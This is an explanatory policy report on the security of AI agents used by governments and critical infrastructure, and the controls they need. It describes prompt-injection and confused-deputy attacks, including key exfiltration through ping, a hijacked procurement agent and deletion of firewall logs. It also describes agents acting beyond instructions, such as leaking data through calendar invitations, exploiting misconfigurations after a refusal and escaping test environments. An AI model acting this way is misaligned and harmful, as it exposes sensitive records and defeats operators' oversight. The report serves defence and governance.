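# AI agents in government and critical infrastructure: missing controls, assurance and procurement

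## AI agents and enforceable limits

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human intervention. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent can also open a file, change a record, run a command or send a message. Government departments and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water networks, now give agents access to sensitive records, internal networks and operational systems, often without any technical means of limiting, isolating or stopping the agents.

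The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the AI developer Anthropic (2026) told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives a workable description: at least one generative AI model, plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools for a range of discretionary actions. The actions are discretionary because an agent interprets its input and selects its own steps, whereas ordinary software executes steps that a programmer fixed in advance. *Agent Security RFI*, another response to NIST's request, argues that an organisation that deploys an agent therefore has to trust its judgement as well as its execution.

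### One task, from letter to reply

Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to handle its post. The agent's model is a large language model, which takes in and produces text. Its tools are the functions the model can call to search the claims database, open a case file or send an email. Its data sources are whatever it reads, including incoming letters, existing files and the office's rule book. Its memory is the notes it keeps from one task to the next. Its credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that other computers accept as proof of what the agent may do.

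A claimant sends a letter reporting that her rent has gone up. The scaffolding puts the letter into the model's context, the text the model works from, alongside the office's standing instructions. The model produces a request to search the database for the claimant's reference number. The scaffolding runs the search with the agent's credentials and adds the result to the context. The model then produces separate requests to open a case file, enter the new rent, and email a reply. It may also save a note to memory, for example that the claimant prefers email.

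The model only produces text. It acts through tools and credentials, and each change it makes passes through another system, such as the database or the mail server, which can refuse it. The letter comes from outside the office but sits in the same context as the office's own instructions. Memory can prolong this problem. Anthropic warns that a false memory entry can steer an agent long after the document it came from is gone, and that an agent can save a false entry by mistake, without an attacker.

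### Instructions and enforcement

The office wants to keep case information from reaching the wrong people. It can tell the agent, in its standing instructions, to email only the claimant, or it can configure the mail server to reject any message from the agent's account unless the recipient matches the address on the claimant's file. Only the mail server's rule is an enforceable limit, which is a restriction applied outside the model so that it holds whatever the model outputs.

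*ActPlane* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules on agents through the operating system, observes that language models follow instructions only with some probability, and break them through planning errors, injected text and the side effects of tools. Training does not make compliance certain. How often a model refrains from something it was trained never to do depends on the input and the surrounding context, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, and an attacker may supply the input.

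The mail server refuses the request regardless of why the model produced it. The model may have confused two claimants with the same surname, or hidden text in the letter may have redirected it. It may also have pursued a legitimate goal in an unwanted way without anyone prompting it to. In each case, the server drops the message because the recipient does not match the file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, bases its argument on the fact that such a control works whatever the cause. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program that might be hostile. It assigns the checking to a reference monitor, a component that compares every request with a written policy before anything happens.

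The argument holds only if every request passes through the monitor, the agent cannot tamper with the monitor, and the policy expresses what the office meant. Tampering can be indirect. If the agent can edit the address on the claimant's file, a fraudulent letter announcing a new email address defeats the mail rule, because the agent updates the file and the server then finds a match. The server must check the address against a record that the agent cannot change.

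*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which the policy itself was wrong. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Hidden text in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in a domain name for ping to contact. The automatic lookup of that name then sent the keys to the attacker. An operator who relies on enforceable limits therefore needs evidence that each condition holds. The operator can present this evidence in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

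Operators also have to decide what happens when the monitor fails. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a method for turning written instructions into machine-checked rules. If the rule engine fails, the method blocks the agent's actions by default. This default is sound for an agent that manages a mailbox, but less clearly so for one that controls a pump.

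Some designs use a second AI model to review the actions of the first. The reviewer may catch problems that no rule anticipates, but it is not an enforceable limit in the sense used here. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, does not count enforcement by a language model as deterministic (always giving the same answer to the same request), because the model's output varies and injected text can mislead it too. Human approval comes closer to an enforceable limit, provided the action cannot go ahead without it. But people approve prompts they do not understand, and an agent can produce many of them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) proposes a fixed budget and a rate limit for approval requests.

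The same paper measured which attacks get past a monitor that works as designed. When the monitored agent ran on a small open-weight model, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded; with a larger model from the same family, 12 did. All the successful attacks were on a single task, where they made the agent falsify content through actions that the policy allowed. The monitor therefore determined which attacks could succeed, but how often they did still depended on the model. Both models are far weaker than current commercial ones, so the rates are a poor guide to practice, but the pattern should carry over because it follows from how a monitor works. At the benefits office, the equivalent harm is a reply that reaches the right claimant but misstates their entitlement. Mail rules can't stop such a reply, so someone has to read it.

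### Prompt injection, confused deputies and uninstructed actions

An enforceable limit contains damage whatever the cause, but the choice of further defences depends on what went wrong.

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete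 fix.

Training a model to ignore embedded instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes the attack harder. He puts more weight on restricting what the agent can do. He passes on a rule that a model processing material from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under that rule, the benefits agent could open only the claimant's own file while handling that claimant's letter.

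A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer access rights manipulates into using its rights on their behalf. This can happen without hidden text, as when a clerk who isn't allowed to see his neighbour's file asks for a summary from an agent that can read it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can use the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they record every change under the agent's name.

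A filter for suspicious text will not flag the clerk's polite request, so each time the agent queries the database, the database has to check the rights of the person the agent is acting for. David C regards prompt injection as an attack on an "inherently confusable deputy", so one incident can be both prompt injection and a confused deputy problem. They still need different fixes, because prompt injection depends on how the agent handles outside text, while a confused deputy problem depends on whose rights the system checks.

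An uninstructed action is a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The idea comes from voluntary practices that NIST, the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 16 October 2026. They define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. According to the National Law Review, the agencies treat anything a prompt injection causes as instructed. The agencies use the term "SI", for "super intelligence", regardless of how capable an agent is. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order now tells US executive agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

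In examples Anthropic gave NIST, an agent without access to email relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, deduces salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information, all of which it is allowed to read. Nobody attacked either agent, and neither exceeded its permissions. The calendar example also shows a weakness in the benefits office's mail rule. Information can leave through another tool even when the limit on email works, so the office has to cover every outgoing channel.

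Operators can reduce the risk of uninstructed actions by giving the agent fewer ways to act, monitoring which ones it uses and keeping the ability to stop it. Filtering hostile text and refusing under-privileged requesters don't help, because uninstructed actions involve neither.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies' definition leaves out harm from prompt injection. The writer has a commercial interest in the subject, but the objection is fair when the definition is used for another purpose. An office that reported only uninstructed actions would never report an agent that followed an instruction hidden in a letter. NIST may yet cover both kinds of incident. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan to update NIST's general guidance, with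 one part on cyber security incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### The five controls

- Purpose and access limits stop an agent from using rights that its task does not need. A purpose limit is a technical restriction of an agent to the task it was approved for; vendors call it purpose binding. Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it.
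- Information separation stops material from one file or security level from reaching another, or reaching a person with no right to it, by way of the agent's context, memory or output.
- Isolation stops an agent, and any code it runs, from reaching networks and systems outside its assigned environment.
- Shutdown stops harm from continuing once someone has noticed it. It requires a shutdown procedure, a documented and tested way to halt an agent and revoke its access, often called a kill switch.
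- Independent records stop an agent, or an attacker using it, from erasing or falsifying the evidence of what happened.

Records of an agent's actions need to be kept where the agent cannot change them. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent that installs security patches has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. If the logs had been stored on a system the agent could not write to, the request to clean them up would have failed and left a trace.

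Purpose limits raise a different difficulty because someone has to state the purpose in terms a machine can check. *ActPlane* examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give their programming agents, and reported that 74% of the statements depend on context nobody can define in advance. *Sapien* (2026) argues that fixed policies cannot contain general-purpose agents. It proposes that a language model write a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything from outside. A hostile letter then cannot influence the policy, but the model can still misread the request and enforce the wrong rule. Public bodies can avoid some of these problems by giving each agent one narrow job. The permitted actions for an agent told to "answer letters about housing costs" would fit on a page, but nobody could list them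 for one told to "assist staff".

### Sensitive records, state secrets and machinery

The five controls matter most for controlled unclassified information, classified information and operational technology. Controlled unclassified information is US government information that is not classified but must be protected under government rules, including many records about individuals. Other governments have their own markings for similar material. Classified information is information that a government has formally judged would damage national security if disclosed. Only people with clearance and a need to know may see it. Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches.

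An office can restore a wrongly edited case file from a backup, but it cannot undo a disclosure. If an agent leaks the name of an intelligence source, revoking the agent's credentials prevents further leaks, but the recipient still knows the name. In operational technology, the damage can be physical. A controller works towards a setpoint, a target value such as the pressure in a pipe, and a wrong setpoint can ruin equipment or cut off supply before anyone intervenes.

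Such commands at least take a limited number of forms, so *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* considers them well suited to fixed rules, such as one that blocks any setpoint outside a numerical range. But a range check can't detect when a permitted value is wrong for that moment.

Most of the people who bear these harms did not choose the agent. In the United States, an official formally accepts the risk of running an information system, a step called authorisation to operate, and a utility's managers make a similar judgement about their own plant. Benefits claimants cannot go to a different benefits office, and households do not choose the software that controls their water network. A person named in an investigation file may not know that the file exists, let alone that an agent can read it.

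## Current use and reported controls

A 2020 executive order first required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, five times the 2023 total, according to the Brookings study *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Clearer reporting instructions probably explain part of the growth. Among the uses with a known stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or had yet to go live.

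These totals cover all kinds of AI, including machine-learning systems that sort threats at FBI field offices, so they don't show how many agents are in use. They do show that agencies already use AI in work close to decisions about individuals. The Social Security Administration listed 17 uses, about half its total, that support public services and benefits processing, and the Department of Justice listed 170 uses in law enforcement. The lists omit uses that agencies can't disclose and any AI introduced through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

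### Chatbots and agents at the Pentagon

In December 2025 the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models for more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, and that all three are cleared for sensitive unclassified data. The ChatGPT version centres on chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are copies of the chatbot that a user sets up for a recurring job such as filling in travel forms. The 3 million are therefore people who may use a chatbot, and the figure doesn't show how many agents the Pentagon runs.

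Army recruiters use a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star, which answers questions using a set of approved Army documents. A recruiter can ask which waiver an applicant needs, but still has to read the answer and handle the application.

The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force builds agents alongside military units, using GenAI.mil among other platforms. Its lead, Captain Ryan Hetrick, told an industry summit on 6 November 2026 that an agent developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. He also described an agent that shortened a reporting process for the White House's World Cup task force from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures come from the developer, and MeriTalk's report of the talk mentions no independent measurement. If the 15 hours exclude the time people spend checking the agent's work, the real saving is smaller.

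The word "agent" doesn't show what either tool can do. An officer still has control if the reporting agent only drafts the report and the officer sends it, but if the agent files the report itself, any error goes straight into the record.

### The case for adoption

Agencies have practical reasons to want agents. Federal AI use rose sharply in 2025 while the number of federal employees fell, and senior technology officials have promoted agents as a way to do more with less, according to GovExec's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger*. The workload did not shrink with the workforce, and backlogs harm claimants even though that harm is not recorded as a security incident. Hurt (2026), an executive at ServiceNow, which sells AI software to government, argues in *AI in government* that citizens care about disaster relief arriving and permits getting processed. That point is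 sound regardless of his commercial interest.

Speed matters most in cyber defence. The *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) from Kiteworks, a data-security software vendor, cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders using AI have moved from one system to another in as little as 27 seconds, which is faster than people can review and approve a response. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) expects that agents could become a "force multiplier" for defenders. It said so in a notice about OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

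Staff losses are one argument for using agents, but they also leave agencies with fewer people to supervise those agents. Brookings found that since the start of 2025 the federal government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, and that workforce cuts may have removed specialists hired less than a year earlier.

An agent isn't the only way to reduce a backlog. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggests that organisations also consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes. If the benefits office asks claimants for the same document twice, dropping the second request is safer than automating it.

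### The Five Eyes guidance

Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, two of them American, published that guidance on 1 May 2026. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job requires, as when a calendar agent can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up. If a system checks an agent's permissions only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit a permission that should have lapsed.
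- Behaviour risks come from agents acting in ways their operators did not expect. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent's invented answer can become another agent's input, and the error spreads.
- Accountability risks come from the difficulty of reconstructing what happened. When several agents together approve a wrong payment, the operator may be unable to tell which one caused the error.

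Tighter access rights directly address the first category but do much less for the last two. In the payment example, each agent works within a limited scope, but the error arises from the chain as a whole.

The guidance's central advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The guidance defines neither "low-risk" nor "non-sensitive". Under the guidance, each organisation should classify an agent's actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse, so the organisation that wants to use the agent also decides whether the task qualifies.

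It is also unclear how long the restriction is meant to last. On its own, the sentence rules out an agent that opens benefits files. But the document's conclusion recommends "beginning with" low-risk tasks and deploying in steps, and many of its detailed measures, such as human approval for high-stakes actions, would have little purpose if organisations never went beyond low-risk tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate's July notice supports this looser reading, advising organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. The stricter reading seems better for now, because the guidance tells organisations to put containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and testing methods mature.

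The guidance is not binding. It makes recommendations, sets no penalties or reporting duties, and ends with a disclaimer of liability. It addresses systems that take actions, so the Pentagon's chat services fall largely outside it. An agent that helps an Army division with cyber work falls within it and is hard to describe as low-risk unless its access is very narrow. The US National Security Agency, one of the six authors, is part of the Pentagon.

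### The Market Connections survey

In March 2026, the research firm Market Connections surveyed more than 200 US government technology executives about agents. ServiceNow sponsored the survey. GovExec reports that 53% said their agencies were exploring agents or planning pilots, and 15% said their agencies were implementing agents or had finished doing so. GovExec's *From Adoption to Accountability*, the survey's published summary, adds that 22% were running pilots and 8% had completely integrated agents into their workflows.

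Controls lagged behind, with only 29% having a documented shutdown procedure and 44% having contract clauses on the liability or responsibility of AI vendors. Vendor clauses matter because federal AI projects often involve contractors. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed AI uses on the federal lists for which agencies explained who did the work.

Neither GovExec publication gives a margin of error. A random sample of 200 would have a margin of about 7 percentage points for a result near 50%, and the 29% result could reflect a true figure between about 23% and 35%. These margins are minimums, because neither publication explains how Market Connections chose its respondents. The summary also presents the answers as percentages of agencies, although several executives may work for the same agency.

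A larger problem is that the 29% with a shutdown procedure may be a share of all respondents, only about 37% of whom had agents running, either in pilots or beyond. If so, many of those without a procedure may have had no agent to shut down, and the share of agencies with agents that had a procedure could be anywhere from zero to nearly four in five. The published results don't report answers separately for agencies with agents, so they can't support the summary's warning of a "dangerous gap" at agencies that already use them.

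Other answers are hard to reconcile. GovExec reports that 84% had documented escalation policies and 78% had structured reviews after incidents, yet only 8% had a defined framework for incident response. Respondents may have been thinking of general IT procedures when they answered the first two questions and of agents when they answered the third. Some of those without a documented "kill switch" may also have an ordinary procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, though it might not cover an agent's credentials or the tasks it has already started. The summary also gives 79% both as the share of agencies that "mandate" human involvement in the most critical work and as the share of leaders who "say they want" it, but an agency can want human approval without having any mechanism that requires it.

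The survey's sponsor, ServiceNow, has an interest in the result. The survey summary concludes that agencies should unify oversight in a single platform, and ServiceNow sells one. The US government's central purchasing agency also describes an agreement that supplies ServiceNow's AI software to federal agencies (GSA, 2025). GovExec's article discloses that GovExec owns Market Connections.

The adoption figures are still plausible. Workday's *New Research*, from another software vendor, found that 13% of federal respondents used agents broadly across departments. But the ServiceNow figures may be imprecise, because Hurt's account of the survey puts nearly a third of agencies at the exploring stage and another 30% at the planning stage, which together exceed the published 53%. He also writes that most deployments still serve one team with one use. The ServiceNow survey is decent evidence that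 agents were common in plans and pilots by March 2026 and much rarer in routine work, but poor evidence of how many running agents an agency could stop.

### Kiteworks' government figures

The starkest numbers on government come from Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025). The research firm Centiment surveyed 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in the last quarter of 2025, across ten industries and eight regions. Government respondents reported missing controls more often than the sample as a whole:

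| Missing control | All respondents | Government | 95% interval if 21 government respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose binding | 63% | 90% | 71–97% |
| Network isolation | 55% | 81% | 60–92% |
| Kill switch | 60% | 76% | 55–89% |

Kiteworks does not state how many of the 225 respondents worked in government, but the number may be 21. The forecast gives 13 different percentages for government, and each matches a whole number of people out of 21. Groups of 42 or 58 would also fit, but 21 is close to the average of 22.5 respondents across the ten industries. If the group was 21, the 90% represents 19 people and the 76% represents 16.

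The last column shows how uncertain such small numbers are, even if we generously assume that the respondents were a random sample. The interval for kill switches includes the 60% average for all respondents, so that result alone does not show that government lags behind other sectors. The purpose-binding result is stronger evidence of a lag. But the government group may mix several countries, so none of the three figures can be assumed to describe the United States, the United Kingdom or any other single country.

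Kiteworks's own data do not support its interpretation of the figures as showing governments "deploying AI agents they cannot constrain". Of the same 21 respondents, 95% (all but one) planned no agents that connect to other software through programming interfaces, and 90% planned no decision-making agents. The forecast also claims that every organisation in the survey had agentic AI on its roadmap, but its list of agentic uses includes internal assistants and email drafting. These may be no more than chatbots, and an organisation that runs only a chatbot has much less need of a kill switch.

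Kiteworks' newsletter *Your AI Agent Will Eventually Misbehave. Can You Stop It?* presents government as an example of the organisations deploying agents "most aggressively", whereas the forecast describes government as making very little use of advanced automation. The newsletter then recommends the kind of product Kiteworks sells. The forecast better supports the conclusion that few of the public bodies surveyed had these controls ready for the agents they might later adopt.

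The follow-up survey, from the second quarter of 2026, does not settle the matter. Of its 459 respondents, about 18 (4%) worked in federal government. The Kiteworks report on the survey gives the share of all organisations with a kill switch as 30% in one place and 21% in another, and Kiteworks uses the lower figure to argue that the gap has widened since the forecast. The two surveys' samples differ in size and make-up, so a change in the results may not reflect a change in practice.

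### Checks on self-reported controls

Executives have little to gain by admitting that they lack a shutdown procedure, so their admissions are reasonable evidence that many organisations have none, or that the people in charge don't know of one. A "yes" is weaker evidence, because the respondent may be describing a document or a switch that nobody has tried. In the follow-up survey, 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested whether they could terminate an agent. Purpose binding is even harder to report accurately, because one respondent may count a written instruction to the model while another counts only a restriction that the database applies.

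Audit offices can ask for test records and inspect systems. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed AI projects at the Pentagon. Outsiders can check less from the federal lists. For "high-impact" uses, those whose output is the main basis for an outcome, the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to give extra information about testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of this information. An agency that left an entry blank may still have run the test, but outsiders have no evidence that it did.

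Agencies also decide which uses count as high-impact. Between 2024 and 2025 they removed 32 uses from the higher-risk group, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, they said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. An AI agent that gathers the evidence and drafts the decision for an official to sign could avoid the extra reporting for the same reason, even if the official rarely changes the draft.

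## Access rights and agent identity

An agent can do only what its credentials allow, so the operator's first control is choosing which credentials to give it. Many agents hold far more authority than their task needs, usually because someone took shortcuts during set-up and nobody revisited them.

### How agents acquire too much authority

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it use a person's login. NIST staff warned against this in August 2026 in *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), which argues that agents should have their own identities. @IT's Japanese article on the post, *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, explains that when an agent shares a person's credentials, it becomes hard to establish which of them carried out an action. This creates both legal and security problems when the action is a bank transfer or the release of a medical record.

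An agent that uses a person's login gains every right that person has. A benefits clerk may still have access she never uses from two earlier jobs, and an agent with her login could use all of it within minutes. If the agent runs on her computer under her account, it can also reach her files. It may find passwords that someone left in a settings file and use them to gain more access.

Operators also grant broad rights deliberately, because narrow rights lead to refused requests, and each refusal stops the job until someone in IT deals with it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox in the organisation. Broad rights save trouble at the start, and nothing later prompts anyone to reduce them.

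Other agents keep rights that a system checked only once. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent uses a third-party scheduling component that nobody reviewed properly. The agent obtains its permissions at start-up and reuses them. An attacker who takes over the component can call account-management functions because no system checks individual requests. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

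When one agent trusts another, the trusted agent gains authority that no access list shows. If a payments agent pays whatever a purchasing agent marks as approved, the purchasing agent can in effect make payments, even though its listed permissions don't include that right.

### The procurement agent

The procurement scenario in the Five Eyes guidance combines several of these faults. The organisation gives the agent broad access to reduce friction, and evaluates the permissions only at first deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

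Suppose an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in an agent's workflow, such as one that looks up exchange rates. Neither the tool nor the attacker has any rights in the finance system, but the agent does. The agent reads whatever the tool returns, so a carefully worded result can lead it to request a contract change or the approval of a payment. The finance system checks the agent's credentials, which are valid, and carries out the request, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

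The resulting log entry is accurate. The procurement agent did approve the payment, and the finance system recorded the identity that logged in. But to an investigator, the approval would look like thousands of others. Software that looks for unusual behaviour is unlikely to flag it, because this agent normally approves payments. To expose the fraud, the log would have to link the approval to whatever prompted it, including the exchange-rate result that the agent read just beforehand.

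The finance system could prevent the payment by comparing each invoice with a staff member's order, stored in a record that neither the agent nor its tools can change. A better log would only shorten the investigation after the payment.

### The NIPRNet case

*Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) recounts allegations that WIRED published on 29 October 2026. According to the allegations, a contractor for the consultancy Accenture connected a personal Claude Code account to a sensitive Pentagon system, and the agent ran there for two months under the contractor's login. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds controlled unclassified information. It runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information, which is heavily secured but connects to the internet.

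According to a source who spoke to WIRED, the contractor gave the agent the login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The login gave the agent administrator rights and let it bypass the usual sign-in checks. The agent also needed internet access for its work, and while online it appears to have sent the credentials, other passwords and a map of the network to a third-party website. WIRED did not name the website, but reported that NIST had flagged it as high risk because of a flaw that attackers could use to make a coding agent steal credentials.

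TechRadar's *It's 100 percent a national security threat* describes the credential leak as confirmed, but Constantin and IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* write only that the agent "appears" to have sent the credentials. The weaker wording suits a story that rests on unnamed sources. IBTimes UK adds that the reporting does not establish any access to classified networks, and that there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the website's flaw. It is therefore unclear whether hidden text caused the transfer or the agent sent the data without any instruction.

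Accenture said the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not name the investigators or say whether it was denying the connection itself as well as the leak. The Pentagon told WIRED that it does not comment on the status of its networks or systems. WIRED's sources also said that Accenture should have reported the incident within 72 hours and at first did not report it. According to IBTimes UK, nobody has publicly established whether the contractual reporting rule applied.

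The alleged incident still illustrates a weakness, because no step in it requires unusual skill. The Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain in March 2026, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the government's authority to impose such restrictions. If the connection came after the exclusion, as TechRadar implies, the ban did not prevent it. Such bans are rules for people and purchasing departments, and they do not by themselves block a coding agent that has an account, a computer and someone's login.

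A registry of approved agents would not catch an agent that uses a person's login, because the system treats the agent as that person. An employer can make logins harder to hand over by tying them to a physical security key, though an agent on the employee's own machine may still be able to use a session that the employee has opened. Employers can reduce the risk further by restricting which programs staff can install and which outside services their machines can contact.

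Staff bring in unapproved agents because they save work, so an approved tool that does the same job would remove much of the temptation. Punishment alone may make matters worse, because it gives a contractor who has broken a rule a reason to keep quiet about what the agent did.

### A separate identity for each agent

The first step in fixing borrowed logins is to give each agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, listing it in a registry that ties it to an approved role, and rejecting any agent or key that isn't in the registry. The operator can then tell the agent's actions from the clerk's in a log and, in an emergency, revoke the agent's access without locking out the clerk.

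MeriTalk reports that at a federal technology event on 2 December 2026, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate named missing agent identities as one of three gaps in current deployments, along with poor visibility of what agents do and no quick way to disable them. Appgate is developing a product for disabling agents quickly, so Pillai has an interest in this diagnosis, but his diagnosis is consistent with the government agencies' advice.

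A separate identity does not by itself stop a clerk from looking up his neighbour's file through the benefits agent, because an agent that serves every clerk has the right to open every file. The request has to carry the clerk's identity as well as the agent's. If A is the set of actions the agent may take, P those the person may take and T those the current task requires, the database should permit only A ∩ P ∩ T, the actions in all three sets. Opening the neighbour's file is in A but not in P, so the database denies the request.

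The clerk's identity can get lost when one agent passes work to another. @IT mentions Transaction Tokens, which carry the details of the original authorisation through a chain of calls, among the building blocks NIST staff have identified. Agents can also create sub-agents, and the Five Eyes agencies advise against letting an agent delegate its rights unless the delegation expires and the system records who granted what.

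Identity checks also don't show what has influenced an agent. The agencies recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This would expose an impostor or a tampered program, but an agent hijacked by prompt injection would still pass, because the injection changes only the text the model reads. For the same reason, authenticating messages between agents confirms that the procurement agent sent an approval, but not whether a prompt injection caused it.

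### Short-lived credentials

An agent proves its identity with a credential, which attackers can steal. Many services accept a long-lived key, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. @IT notes that such keys can end up as readable text in settings files and logs. The Five Eyes agencies recommend replacing them with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed. John Sahlin of the contractor GDIT called this approach "zero persistent anything" at the December event.

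In the NIPRNet case, anyone who obtained the contractor's password from the website could in principle have used it until someone changed it. A credential that expired after ten minutes would probably have been useless by the time an attacker found it. Another safeguard, DPoP, ties a token to a secret key held by the program that requested it, so an attacker who steals the token cannot use it without the key. NIST (2026) published the final version of its guidance on protecting such tokens on 15 September.

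Keeping credentials out of the model's context also helps. The model can request to open a file, and separate software can attach the credential before forwarding the request. The model then has no password to reveal to a website. This protection fails if the agent can run commands on the machine where that software stores its keys.

Expiring credentials do little to stop an agent from misusing its rights while they are valid. Software that can open hundreds of files a minute can open thousands before a ten-minute credential expires. A hijacked agent can also keep renewing its credentials while its task is running. The service that issues credentials therefore has to check that the task is still open and still needs them. That service also becomes a valuable target, because whoever controls it can create access for any agent.

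### A check before every action

The Five Eyes agencies recommend that a central "policy decision point" verify identity and authorisation for each request. This is the reference monitor from the benefits office example, applied to access rights. Checking every request removes the fault in the customer support scenario, where an old permission still worked after circumstances had changed. Like any enforceable limit, the check has to run outside the model.

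Access lists can supply A and P, but T, the actions the task requires, is harder because someone has to work it out for each job. The office could approximate T by allowing the agent, while it handles a letter, to open only the file whose reference number the letter quotes. The database can enforce that rule exactly, but the rule still fails if a man writes in and quotes his former wife's reference number. The agent then opens her file, which the rule permits, for a purpose that nobody at the office would approve.

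The software-update agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider shows a similar failure. A rule protecting the log folder would have stopped that request, but in a folder where the agent has to delete files, no such rule can distinguish a necessary deletion from a malicious one.

Rich Authorization Requests, a method for requesting more detailed permissions, lets an application ask to pay one named supplier a stated sum instead of asking for access to payments in general. An attacker who redirects the agent after the permission is granted gains little from it. But if the agent misread an invoice before making the request, it will ask for permission to make the wrong payment, and a check that only compares the payment with the permission will miss the error.

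The access check can also contain mistakes. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that practices issued by NIST and two other US agencies in October 2026 tell organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". After a refusal, one of the first things an agent tries may be a forgotten administrator account that no person has tried in years. Operators therefore need to test the rules with an agent that is trying to get round them.

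Asking a person to approve every action is a poor substitute. @IT reports that NIST staff compare it to repeated login prompts, which people tire of and begin to approve by reflex. Reflexive approval also damages accountability, because it leaves a record of consent to something the person never considered. NIST staff describe an alternative called a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range. For the benefits agent, the plan might cover one file, one change to the rent and one reply. A request to open a second file would halt the job, and a clerk would see one unusual prompt instead of fifty routine ones.

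### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which produces practical security guides with industry, is leading US work on agent identity and access rights. On 5 February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), which received more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles.

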